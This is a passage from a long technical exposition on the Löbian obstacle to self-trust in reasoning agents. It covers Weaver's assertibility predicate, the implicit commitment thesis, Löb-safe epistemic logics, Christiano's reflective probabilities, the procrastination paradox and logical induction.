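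The rule is harmless only if T is sound. The theory U, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves that 0 = 1 is provable. With the rule, it would also prove 0 = 1. Even a sound theory cannot prove in general that the rule adds nothing to it. It would have to prove □□φ → □φ for every φ, but by Löb's theorem it proves an instance of this only when it already proves □φ.

It also matters what □ refers to. So far it has meant provability in T without the rule. Suppose a designer wants it to cover proofs that use the rule as well, and write □ᵣ for this wider kind of provability. The enlarged theory proves

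□ᵣ□ᵣφ → □ᵣφ,

because one more use of the rule turns a proof of □ᵣφ into a proof of φ. But this is an instance of the soundness schema, with □ᵣφ as the sentence, so by Löb's theorem the theory proves □ᵣφ. The rule then gives φ, whatever φ is, and the theory is inconsistent. The numbered levels in the Nuprl system's version of the rule prevent this.

### Four ways to know that a proof exists

The mathematician Nik Weaver looked for a weaker kind of self-trust that would still let an agent act. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), he imagines a machine M that reasons in a theory S and may take a certain action only after proving a sentence φ. He describes four cases, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which M seems to know enough to act but is not allowed to.

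| Case | What M has established | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | An assistant that reasons in S has proved φ | M can infer □φ but not φ |
| Reflective trust | S has a proof of φ, but it is too long to write out | M can infer □φ but not φ |
| Reflectively coherent trust | ∀n □φ(n), when the action requires ∀n φ(n) | M may have no proof of the general sentence |
| Disjunctive trust | φ ∨ □φ | M may be unable to prove either half |

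In the first case, M could ask the assistant for its proof and check every line, but M already knows what the result will be.

Some readers saw no problem here, arguing that people and machines make mistakes, so a careful reasoner should be less than certain of anyone else's results, and perhaps of its own. This is good advice for an agent that reasons with probabilities, but M either has a proof or doesn't, and has no way to be fairly confident. M has also established that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so the chance of a mistake isn't what holds it back.

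A simple remedy is to let M act on □φ whenever it may act on φ, and likewise on □□φ, □□□φ and so on. This deals with the first two cases but not the others. Deleting every □ from what M proves would go too far, because it can turn truths into falsehoods. For example, PA proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it can prove 0 = 1. Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

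The simple remedy also fails to let M rely on an assistant that works the same way M does. Suppose the assistant lights a lamp once it has proved φ with any number of boxes in front. When the lamp comes on, M can prove that some number of boxes is enough, but it can't identify the number, and it isn't permitted to act on that proof.

A parable from the debate over this remedy suggests that M may be right to hold back. A mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis adviser accepted it, he accepted it because his own adviser did, and so on back forever. Each of them checked that the person before them reasoned as carefully as they did, but nobody ever proved the theorem. If the assistant displayed the number of boxes along with the lamp, M would know that the chain was finite and ended in a proof.

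### An assertibility predicate

Weaver's own proposal is to add a predicate for assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. In mathematics, that means an argument that really does establish the sentence, whether or not it is a formal proof in some particular theory. Weaver writes the predicate as a box, but a filled box, ■, will keep it apart from provability here. He gives it six axioms:

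1. ■(φ ∨ ψ) ↔ ■φ ∨ ■ψ
2. ■(φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ■φ ∧ ■ψ
3. ∃n ■φ(n) → ■∃n φ(n)
4. ∀n ■φ(n) ↔ ■∀n φ(n)
5. ■(φ → ψ) → (■φ → ■ψ)
6. φ → ■φ

The last axiom is called capture. For ordinary provability it would mean that every truth is provable, which is false. Weaver defends it for assertibility by reading the sentences constructively, so that φ means that there is a justification for φ. Anyone who has a justification for φ can recognise it as one, and recognising it justifies ■φ.

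Weaver leaves out the converse, ■φ → φ, which is called release. Adopting it would mean affirming that every justification is sound, including any that had used release itself, and he considers that circular. He also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain ■, so the theory does not assume that every sentence either is or isn't assertible.

Without these two principles, self-reference is harmless. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to ¬■λ ("this sentence is not assertible"). If λ holds, then so does ¬■λ, but capture gives ■λ. So λ leads to a contradiction, and the theory proves ¬λ. Without release or excluded middle, the argument stops there. With release, ¬λ would give ¬■λ, which is λ again, and the theory would be inconsistent. With excluded middle, the theory would prove ■(0 = 1).

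Weaver then builds a theory S■ from S. He adds the six axioms, extends induction to sentences that contain ■, and includes one more axiom, which states that all of the axioms listed so far are assertible. The new theory proves a single statement about all of its own theorems:

for every sentence φ, □φ → ■φ.

Here □ means provability in S■ itself. The proof shows by induction that every line of any derivation is assertible. An axiom is assertible by the extra axiom, or by capture if it is the extra axiom itself. A line that follows from earlier lines is assertible because axioms 4 and 5 carry assertibility through each inference.

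S■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Like PA, it can prove that for every n, it proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements about a particular n is therefore assertible, and by axiom 4, so is the general statement, Con(S■). This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because S■ proves only ■Con(S■) and cannot infer Con(S■) from it.

M can still act on the result, because under Weaver's box rule ■φ permits any action that φ permits. In the first two cases, M proves □φ and therefore ■φ. In the third, M goes from ∀n □φ(n) to ∀n ■φ(n), and then to ■∀n φ(n). In the fourth, capture turns φ ∨ □φ into ■φ ∨ ■φ, which is just ■φ.

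### What assertibility guarantees

Because M can now act on ■φ, it matters whether S■ can prove ■φ when φ is false. Weaver shows that if S is sound, S■ cannot prove a false sentence of arithmetic, with or without a fixed number of ■s in front. He builds a list of false sentences in levels. The false sentences of arithmetic are at level 0, and ■φ is added one level after φ. A false sentence of arithmetic with k ■s in front is therefore on the list by level k, and no theorem of S■ is on the list at any level.

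The protection comes from the soundness of S, not from what S■ proves about itself. Weaver notes that all the axioms remain true if every sentence counts as assertible, including 0 = 1. S■ therefore proves that its theorems are assertible even if S is unsound. If S is U, then S■ proves ■(0 = 1), and by axiom 5 it proves ■φ for every φ. The box rule then permits M to take any action that the rule could ever permit.

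Requiring that a successor "proves that all its theorems are assertible" therefore lets in both good and bad agents. If a designer used this proof to choose among candidate theories, every candidate would pass, so the test would not help the designer choose. This is a Goodhart-style failure, although the box rule is still useful to a machine whose theory is sound for some other reason.

The lamp also remains a problem. If the assistant follows the box rule, M may learn only that φ is assertible with some unknown number of boxes in front. From this, M can't use the axioms to derive ■φ, or φ with any other fixed number of boxes. Weaver's proof doesn't cover such claims either, because at any given level, a false sentence with enough boxes in front is not yet on the list.

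### Letting the second machine act

The four cases concern a machine that uses results from elsewhere to decide for itself what to do. Weaver says building a successor is harder, because the parent has to endorse every judgment the successor might make. One solution he suggests is to let the successor prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

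If the successor must be able to act, Weaver offers a more unusual construction. Let Γ mean "the goal is reached", and let ■ᵏΓ be Γ with k boxes in front. There is an endless line of agents M₁, M₂, M₃, …, and each Mᵢ has a constant κᵢ. The axioms state that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. Agent Mᵢ takes an action only if it can prove that doing so leads to ■ᵏΓ, where k is κᵢ. M₁ can then approve activating M₂:

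| Step | What M₁ proves on the supposition that it activates M₂ | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M₂ takes some action n | M₂ has something to fall back on |
| 2 | The shared theory proves that if M₂ takes n, then Γ holds with κ₂ boxes | M₂'s code |
| 3 | That conditional is assertible | Theorems are assertible |
| 4 | It is assertible that M₂ takes n | Capture |
| 5 | Γ holds with κ₂ + 1 boxes, which is κ₁ boxes | Steps 3 and 4, axiom 5 |

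All the agents reason in the same theory, and each can approve the next. The extra box in step 5 comes from relying on M₂'s proof, much as κ dropped by one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric polymorphism. The constants cannot all be ordinary whole numbers, since those can't decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, because a proof uses only finitely many of them. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem as stated has a standard solution.

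This construction is vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button, and every agent can fall back on pressing it. Step 1 then holds, and the rest of the argument permits M₁ to activate M₂ instead of pressing. M₂ may likewise activate M₃, and so on for every later agent. They can all follow their rules without any of them ever pressing the button. They have proved ■ᵏΓ with a nonstandard number of boxes, which is too weak to guarantee that Γ ever happens.

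### What someone who accepts a theory is committed to

People who accept PA usually also accept that it is consistent and sound, although neither claim follows from its axioms. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts such a theory is already committed to these further claims. The thesis could give an agent grounds for self-trust other than a proof in its own theory.

Philosophers disagree about what "committed" means. *Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) distinguishes two readings. Walter Dean takes the thesis to mean that someone who accepts a theory is obliged to accept the extra statements, while Leon Horsten takes it to mean only that they are entitled to. Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021) argues that reflecting on a theory one accepts can warrant belief in its consistency without justifying that belief.

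Dean also argues against the thesis, as *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022) explains. He calls a theory epistemically stable if some view about the foundations of mathematics justifies that theory and nothing stronger. For example, someone might accept only reasoning about concrete finite objects and hold that a certain weak theory captures all such reasoning. If they also had to accept the theory's consistency, their view would have to justify a stronger theory after all. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, likewise find that the usual reading of the thesis is incompatible with well-established positions.

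The argument does not apply to most people who use PA, since few of them hold that PA is the exact limit of what they can justify. It does show that accepting the axioms is not enough, because the reasons for accepting them also matter. An agent whose designers simply installed a theory may have no such reasons.

### Two principles that yield uniform reflection

Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) formalize the thesis in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*. They write 𝓘(T) for the implicit commitments of an arithmetical theory T and propose two principles about 𝓘(T). Both principles refer to S¹₂, a weak theory of arithmetic that is strong enough to formalize polynomial-time computations.

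- **Invariance.** Suppose a fast procedure turns every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in T′, and S¹₂ proves that it always works. Then everything in 𝓘(T) is also in 𝓘(T′).
- **Reflection.** If S¹₂ proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every number n, then ∀n φ(n) is in 𝓘(T).

Invariance means that a person's commitments shouldn't depend on how they write down their axioms. The reflection principle applies to someone who has adopted φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on as axioms and can easily see that the list covers every number. It would be odd for that person to refuse to accept that φ(n) holds for every number n.

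Neither principle does much alone. Invariance holds if a theory's only commitments are its own theorems. The reflection principle adds no theorems to many ordinary theories, including PA. Together, however, they imply that 𝓘(T) contains uniform reflection for T. As before, write x:φ for "x encodes a proof of φ". The argument takes one formula φ at a time:

1. Like PA, T proves (x:φ(y)) → φ(y) for any particular numbers x and y.
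2. Let T′ be T with all these sentences added as axioms. They were already theorems, so T′ proves nothing new, and a fast procedure turns its proofs into proofs in T.
3. By the reflection principle, 𝓘(T′) contains the general sentence ∀x ∀y ((x:φ(y)) → φ(y)).
4. This is equivalent to ∀y (□φ(y) → φ(y)), which is uniform reflection for φ.
5. By invariance, everything in 𝓘(T′) is also in 𝓘(T), so 𝓘(T) contains it too.

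Łełyk and Nicolai also show that the principles require nothing beyond this, since both hold when 𝓘(T) is exactly what follows from T plus uniform reflection for T.

The argument depends mainly on step 2. T proves each sentence in step 1, but has no single proof that covers them all. Listing them as axioms makes it trivial to see that none is missing, and the reflection principle then gives the general statement. Someone who doubts that T is sound could reasonably accept each sentence because T proves it, but not accept that re-labelling theorems as axioms commits them to anything new.

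The results also apply to bad theories. Anyone who accepts U is committed to uniform reflection for U and, since U proves that 0 = 1 is provable, to 0 = 1. Working out these commitments would expose U as a bad theory, but other mistakes would go unnoticed. If an agent's theory contains a false but harmless-looking axiom about its processor, the agent is committed to the truth of everything that follows from that axiom, and no contradiction need appear.

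Commitment also does not allow an agent to trust a copy of itself. An agent that reasons in T and accepts its commitments in effect reasons in T+1, but so does its copy, and trusting the copy would require T+2. Łełyk and Nicolai consider repeating the step, but this only moves both the agent and its copy to T+2 and beyond, with a philosophical reason for each step.

### Believability

Cezary Cieśliński took a more cautious approach, which Głowacki and Łełyk also describe. He uses a predicate for "believable" to explain why someone who accepts a theory should accept general statements that the theory can't prove. He derives that such statements are believable from axioms about believability and the fact that we accept the theory.

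He was addressing a problem for deflationists about truth, who hold that sentences such as "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4" express everything there is to know about truth. A theory that contains only these sentences is too weak to prove, for instance, that a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. Adding uniform reflection lets the theory prove such facts, so deflationists need some right to use it.

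Głowacki and Łełyk conclude that their mathematical results favour believability over its main competitors. They also find that believability in its current form doesn't do everything Cieśliński wanted, because it doesn't support the view that the notion of truth is epistemically light. As with Weaver's ■, an agent's designers still have to decide whether the agent may act on "φ is believable" as it would on φ.

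### Keeping trust outside the logic

Some critics think the Löbian obstacle comes from looking for trust inside the theory. A theory's sentences are only symbols until someone says what they refer to. Soundness is a claim about how those symbols match the world, and the theory doesn't contain that match. Any agent that acts on a proof, even its own, must already assume that the match is good. This assumption doesn't depend on who found the proof, so the agent should extend it to other agents' proofs. On this view, Löb's theorem shows only that the theory can't prove the assumption, which we had no reason to expect it to do.

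The assumption helps only if it changes the agent's decisions, because otherwise the agent still can't approve its successor. A designer therefore has to specify how it changes them. Suppose the agent reasons in T but decides what to do as if T were sound. Its decisions then follow a stronger theory, T plus the soundness of T. The agent can trust a successor that decides by T alone, but a successor built like itself also decides by the stronger theory, which the agent has not assumed to be sound.

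The critics answer that the agents need to share only proofs in T, because the parent can use a valid proof in T whatever else the successor assumes. This doesn't resolve the difficulty, which is that the parent has to decide before the successor has found any proofs, and has to rely on what the successor will do with them. The critics regard the successor's conduct as a separate problem, but it is the main problem for anyone who wants to delegate a task.

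Much of this disagreement comes from two uses of the word "trust". If trust means using the results of another machine's search, trust outside the logic is enough, and the designers can build it into the agent as a rule. This delegation is useful, and one could extend it by placing a proof checker between the successor and its actions. If trust means handing over open-ended decisions, the parent must draw a conclusion about proofs that don't exist yet, and it still needs a method for doing so even if the assumption is called "outside the logic".

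A more radical option is to use logic only as a tool and have another system, such as a learned policy, decide when to rely on it. Then nothing has to prove its own soundness. Capable systems may well work this way, but this option doesn't explain why the other system should be trustworthy.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use formal theories of what agents know and believe, writing Kφ for "the agent knows φ" and Bφ for "the agent believes φ". Many of these theories assume self-trust. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) argues that the usual theories become inconsistent once agents can consider sentences about their own knowledge and beliefs.

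The best-known logic of knowledge, S5, has these principles:

- if the agent knows φ → ψ and knows φ, it knows ψ,
- Kφ → φ, so whatever the agent knows is true,
- ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, so if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't, and
- if φ is a theorem, so is Kφ, a rule called necessitation.

From these one can derive Kφ → KKφ, known as positive introspection. K then satisfies the three derivability conditions, and Löb's theorem applies if the language contains a sentence equivalent to "if I know this sentence, then φ". Since Kφ → φ is an axiom for every φ, the agent therefore knows every sentence, true or false.

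Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, drops the third principle, which is hard to believe of any human being, but assumes positive introspection directly. It fails in the same way. The standard logic of belief, KD45, doesn't claim that beliefs are true. It does claim that the agent never believes a contradiction, and that is enough to cause trouble:

1. ¬B(0 = 1) is an axiom, so B(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is a theorem.
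2. By necessitation, the agent believes this theorem.
3. By the inner form of Löb's theorem, the agent believes 0 = 1, which contradicts step 1.

This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem with belief in place of proof. Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann's logic of knowledge and belief fails in both respects.

Banning self-referring sentences could avoid all this, and the usual versions of these logics don't contain such sentences. Ahrenbach replies that people understand them easily, and that game theorists rely on something similar. Game theorists define a fact as common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge, so the definition refers to itself.

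Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop both kinds of introspection. They keep Kφ → φ, the consistency of belief, and the principle that knowledge implies belief. Each adds a modest condition on belief. In the first, an agent that believes φ must not believe that it doesn't know φ. In the second, weaker logic, it must not know that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger condition that the agent believe that it knows φ, partly because it would make the agent overconfident and partly because it would restore positive introspection for belief.

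Without positive introspection, the proof of Löb's theorem fails. But both logics keep Kφ → φ and necessitation, which together give a contradiction when applied to a sentence λ equivalent to ¬Kλ ("I don't know this sentence"). The argument is the same one that ruled out the soundness schema for Rosser's and Feferman's predicates.

Ahrenbach's logics avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but they are still vulnerable to self-reference. His models show that the logics are consistent for ordinary sentences. They don't cover self-referential sentences such as λ, which he wants his agents to be able to consider.

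To repair them, a designer would have to give up Kφ → φ or necessitation. Ahrenbach mentions agents without Kφ → φ. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents modest because they trust particular claims they have proved but have no general confidence in themselves. Ahrenbach leaves them for future work, since a notion of knowledge that doesn't imply truth would need a strong philosophical defence. Weaver left out the corresponding principle, release, which was easier for him because he never claimed that his predicate was knowledge.

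## Self-trust stated in probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities, unlike one that demands proof, can be 90 per cent sure of φ. It can also be slightly unsure what its own probabilities are, and this second kind of doubt keeps Löb's theorem from applying.

Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent assigns to φ. Nate Soares, in his *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, lists what it takes for such numbers to fit together. Every truth of logic gets 1, every contradiction gets 0, and for any φ and ψ,

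P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

An assignment that meets these rules is called coherent. Readers of the walkthrough pointed out that equivalent sentences must also get the same probability, which the rules as written don't seem to guarantee. A coherent assignment amounts to giving each model a weight, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. If the agent also gives probability 1 to every axiom of a theory T, such as PA, it gives probability 1 to every theorem of T.

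The agent's own language needs a symbol, Pr, for these probabilities. P(φ) = 0.7 is a fact about the agent, whereas Pr(φ) = 0.7 is a sentence the agent can believe, reject or doubt.

### Löb's theorem with a threshold

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong worked out what Löb's theorem would look like for such a system. The natural version is that for every threshold c above 0,

if T ⊢ (Pr(φ) ≥ c → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

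If this held, probabilities would not help, because an agent could prove "if I am 90 per cent sure of φ, then φ" only when it could already prove φ.

Armstrong replaced the three derivability conditions with versions that allow for an error ε, which can be as small as we like but must be above 0.

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − ε.
- T proves that if Pr(φ → ψ) ≥ 1 − x and Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − y, then Pr(ψ) ≥ 1 − x − y.
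- T proves that if Pr(φ) ≥ x, then Pr(Pr(φ) ≥ x − ε) ≥ 1 − ε.

The third condition means the agent knows its own probabilities almost exactly. To see how the inexactness affects Löb's proof, suppose T proves that if Pr(φ) ≥ 0.8, then φ. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ".

1. Suppose Pr(L) ≥ 0.91. The sentence "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ" then has a probability of about 0.91 or more.
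2. By the third condition with ε = 0.01, the agent is at least 99 per cent sure that Pr(L) ≥ 0.9.
3. By the second condition, Pr(φ) is about 0.9 or more. That is above 0.8, so φ follows.
4. So T proves that if Pr(L) ≥ 0.91, then φ.

At this point in the original proof, Löb had derived L itself. Here T proves a slightly weaker statement, because L also covers the case in which Pr(L) lies between 0.9 and 0.91. A smaller ε narrows the gap, but only ε = 0 would close it. The assumption that fails is therefore the exact version of D3, under which the agent knows its own probabilities without error.

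Another proof might still have succeeded where this one breaks down, but Armstrong found a counterexample. T proves that 0 ≠ 1, so it proves Pr(0 ≠ 1) ≥ 0.99. If it also proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it proves Pr(0 = 1) ≤ 0.01. It can therefore refute Pr(0 = 1) ≥ 0.8, and an "if" statement with a false first half is true, so

T ⊢ (Pr(0 = 1) ≥ 0.8 → 0 = 1).

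The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would give 0 = 1 for any threshold above 0, so the theorem fails in every consistent system of this kind.

In the task with two registers, the parent could not rule out that its copy would ever prove 3 × 5 = 12. The agent that uses probabilities can rule out that it, or a copy with the same probabilities, will ever assign that equation a probability of 0.9. But as with Rosser's predicate, it reaches this conclusion by first disproving the equation. To rely on its beliefs about statements it can neither prove nor disprove, the agent needs a general link between its probabilities and what it believes about them.

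Löb's theorem also had uses, such as explaining why two copies of FairBot cooperate. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that results of this kind do not carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities. The post tries instead to get similar cooperation from a related lemma, without Löb's theorem, but asks readers to check the mathematics because it seems too good to be true.

### Knowing one's probabilities to within any margin

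A month before Armstrong's argument, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had produced a draft that supplied such a link. Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the group spent most of its time proving that one version after another could not work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own probability function.

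The reflection principle of the draft is that for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

If the agent gives φ a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701. (To cover probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, a can be negative and b can be above 1.)

The principle also works in the other direction. If the agent assigns any probability above 0 to the claim that a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. If P(φ) were outside that range, the agent would be certain that Pr(φ) was outside it too, and would assign the claim probability 0.

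Yudkowsky, who announced the draft in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, tests it on the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it G, so that G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 0.3. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would have no consistent answer:

- If P(G) is below 0.3, the agent is certain of that, so it is certain of G, and P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is above 0.3, the agent is certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0.
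- If P(G) is exactly 0.3, the agent is certain of that too. It is then certain that G is false, so P(G) is again 0.

The open interval removes the contradiction in the third case, where P(G) is exactly 0.3. The principle requires the agent to be certain that Pr(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within every narrower interval around 0.3, but not that it equals 0.3. The agent can therefore assign probability 0.3 to Pr(G) being very slightly below 0.3, and probability 0.7 to it being exactly 0.3 or very slightly above. Since G is equivalent to Pr(G) being below 0.3, G gets probability 0.3, as assumed.

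In the discussion under the announcement, one of the draft's authors said he would have preferred exact statements but could do without them, just as he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers when writing code.

Philosophers have other ways of handling such sentences. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts a method from the theory of truth that gives some probabilities a range instead of an exact value. In its notice, MIRI objects to the corresponding treatment of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false, because self-reference then leaves a great many ordinary sentences undefined along with the paradoxical ones.

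### Why such an assignment exists

The proof that a reflective assignment exists relies on Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The sentence G shows how it works. An agent told that its probability for G is p should then give G probability 1 if p is below 0.3, and 0 otherwise. A consistent agent would need this answer to equal p, but the graph of the answers jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.3 without touching the diagonal, where the two are equal.

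If the agent is told only that its probability lies within every positive margin of p, then at p = 0.3 the probability may be on either side of 0.3, so any answer from 0 to 1 is acceptable. This fills the jump with a vertical segment, which crosses the diagonal at 0.3.

The full proof does this for all sentences at once:

1. Take the set of all coherent assignments that give 1 to every axiom of T. The set is not empty if T is consistent, and any average of two of its members is also a member.
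2. For each assignment Q in the set, list all the true statements about it of the form "Q(φ) is between a and b", and write them in the agent's language with Pr in place of Q.
3. Match Q with every assignment that is certain of everything on this list. There is always at least one, because T has no axioms about Pr that could conflict with the list.
4. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some assignment P is matched with itself. This P is certain of every statement on its own list, which is what the reflection principle requires.

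Kakutani's theorem also requires the matching to have no gaps of the kind that G caused, and the open intervals ensure this. If a sequence of assignments approaches Q, and Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on every assignment in the sequence also gives φ a value between a and b. This fails for exact values, since a sequence of numbers below 0.3 can approach 0.3 without ever equalling it.

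An early draft stated the theorem only for sentences that don't contain Pr. A reader noticed that this restriction made the theorem trivial, because an assignment that gives every sentence either 0 or 1 would satisfy it. The proof already covered sentences with Pr, so only the statement needed correcting.

The argument shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't provide an algorithm for it. No program could compute such a P exactly, because it would have to assign 1 to everything PA proves and 0 to everything PA refutes, and no program that always answers can separate the two. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* addresses Christiano's question of whether an assignment can be reflective about a formula that defines it. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the right value, though nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are.

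Yudkowsky warned at the time that the result did not remove the Löbian obstacle. To remove it, he wanted a version that a computer could run and a worked example of an agent using that version to modify itself. The theorem also requires only that T be consistent, so reflective assignments exist even for U, which has the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. An agent with such an assignment knows its own probabilities to within any margin but is still certain that PA is inconsistent.

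### What a reflective agent cannot believe about itself

The reflection principle describes the agent from outside. A parent that wants to rely on a copy of itself has to believe the principle, and it cannot. In the agent's own language, the principle would be a single sentence: "for all φ, a and b, if my probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, I am certain that it does."

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that an agent that satisfies the outer principle must give probability 0 to the combination of the inner principle and its own coherence. A simple version of the argument uses another sentence like G. Suppose the agent gives the combination a probability of 0.1, and let G′ be equivalent to Pr(G′) < 0.95. By the outer principle, P(G′) is exactly 0.95. But G′ is false wherever the combination holds, because if Pr(G′) were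 below 0.95, the inner principle would make the agent certain of that and therefore almost certain of G′, which contradicts a probability below 0.95. The agent must therefore give at least 0.1 to G′ being false and at most 0.9 to G′, which contradicts P(G′) being 0.95.

This result ended a plan that the post's author shared with Christiano and Fallenstein. They had hoped for an agent that gave its own reflection principle a small probability and could then raise it by repeatedly supposing the principle true.

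A comment under the post shows that a looser inner principle holds for any single φ and any ε: the agent is certain that if Pr(φ) is between a and b, then it assigns probability greater than 1 − ε to Pr(φ) being between a − ε and b + ε. This is Armstrong's third condition applied to one sentence at a time. A parent would want one statement that covers all sentences, but the commenter recalled that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible when ε is small enough. The discussion contains only a sketch of such a proof, with a request for someone to check it.

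Reflective agents also have strange beliefs about numbers. Let K be a sentence equivalent to Pr(K) < 1. By the same reasoning as before, P(K) is 1, so the agent is certain that Pr(K) is below 1 but above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. It therefore believes that 1 − Pr(K) is above 0 but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, and only a nonstandard model contains such a quantity. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent, reflective assignment for a theory that includes PA gives total probability 0 to the models whose whole numbers are the ordinary ones.

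The reflection principle also does not prevent bad decisions. A commenter under Yudkowsky's announcement describes an agent that can take $5, or take a bet that pays $10 if a certain sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The sentence is another one related to G and has a probability of 0.1, so the bet is worth $9. But suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. The principle does not constrain the probability it gives the sentence conditional on taking the bet. The agent can consistently believe that, if it took the bet, the sentence would probably be true and the bet would be worth less than $5. So it takes the $5, as it expected.

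### The button again

In *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014), Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox also arises for agents that use this logic. The agents in the infinite sequence, each with one chance to press the button, now all use the same reflective assignment P. Let E(n) be the statement that some agent after agent n presses the button. Agent n presses only if P(E(n)) is below 0.99. The following argument shows that no agent presses it.

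1. Suppose that P(E(n)) is below 0.99 for some n.
2. If an agent after n + 1 presses, then an agent after n presses, so E(n + 1) is no more probable than E(n). P(E(n + 1)) is therefore below 0.99 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the assignment is certain that Pr(E(n + 1)) is below 0.99, and so certain that agent n + 1 presses.
4. That makes E(n) certain, which contradicts step 1.
5. So P(E(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and every agent leaves the button alone.

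Every agent is at least 99 per cent sure that the button will be pressed, but it never is. The probability assignment is still coherent because it gives its weight to nonstandard models, in which the button can still be pressed. Lowering the confidence an agent needs before it waits would only make waiting easier, and raising it to 99.9999 per cent would not change the argument.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives an argument of the same form for reflective oracles, a later development of Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how programs will behave, including programs that consult it. It must answer that the button is certain to be pressed eventually, yet it may also answer that no agent presses it.

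The post suggests limiting the agents to continuous utility functions. Under such a function, two histories that agree for long enough have almost the same value, however they differ later. "The button gets pressed at some time" is not continuous, because a press after a billion years has full value and never pressing has none. Discounting the future would make it continuous. The restriction rules out some goals that people may have. Under a continuous utility function, a civilisation that flourishes for some long enough finite time and then dies out must be almost as good as one that flourishes indefinitely.

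### Prices that no trader can beat

A coherent agent gives probability 1 to every theorem, including those whose shortest proofs would fill the universe, but a real program has to form beliefs before it has found the proofs. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced logical induction, a theory of how it might do this.

The program is like a market. On each day n, it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of finitely many sentences. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so we can read a price of 0.6 as a probability of 60 per cent. A theorem prover, called the deductive process, outputs more theorems of T each day. A trader is a procedure that takes the prices as input and outputs what to buy and sell.

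If the market sold φ and its negation at $0.40 each, a trader could buy both for $0.80 and own shares certain to be worth $1. If it kept pricing sentences of some easily recognised type at $0.60 and the theorem prover eventually proved them all, a trader could keep buying them at a profit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a market as satisfying the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the day number.

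The main theorem is that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. A program produces these prices by going through all efficient traders, giving each a limited budget, and searching for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the search can find them because they only have to be approximately right. The program is far too slow for practical use.

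These prices also work for sentences like G. For each day n, take the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.3". Its price on day n approaches 0.3 as n grows.

### Relying on a later price

The self-trust theorem connects today's prices with those of a later day. Choose a sentence φ and a threshold p, and let H be "the price of φ on that later day is above p". In the long run, today's prices satisfy

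P(φ and H) ≳ p × P(H),

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks towards 0 as the days go by. In other words, on the supposition that it will later be more than 90 per cent sure of φ, the program is already about 90 per cent sure of φ or more. It doesn't need to know what it will find out in the meantime, so it meets the Vingean principle for beliefs.

Suppose the program assigns probability 0.6 to the event that its later probability for φ exceeds 0.9. It must then assign a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to φ being true and that event occurring. If it assigned only 0.50, a trader could make money whatever happened.

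| Trade | If the later price is above 0.9 | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Today, sell 0.9 shares in H at $0.60 each | +$0.54, minus $0.90 when H comes true | +$0.54 |
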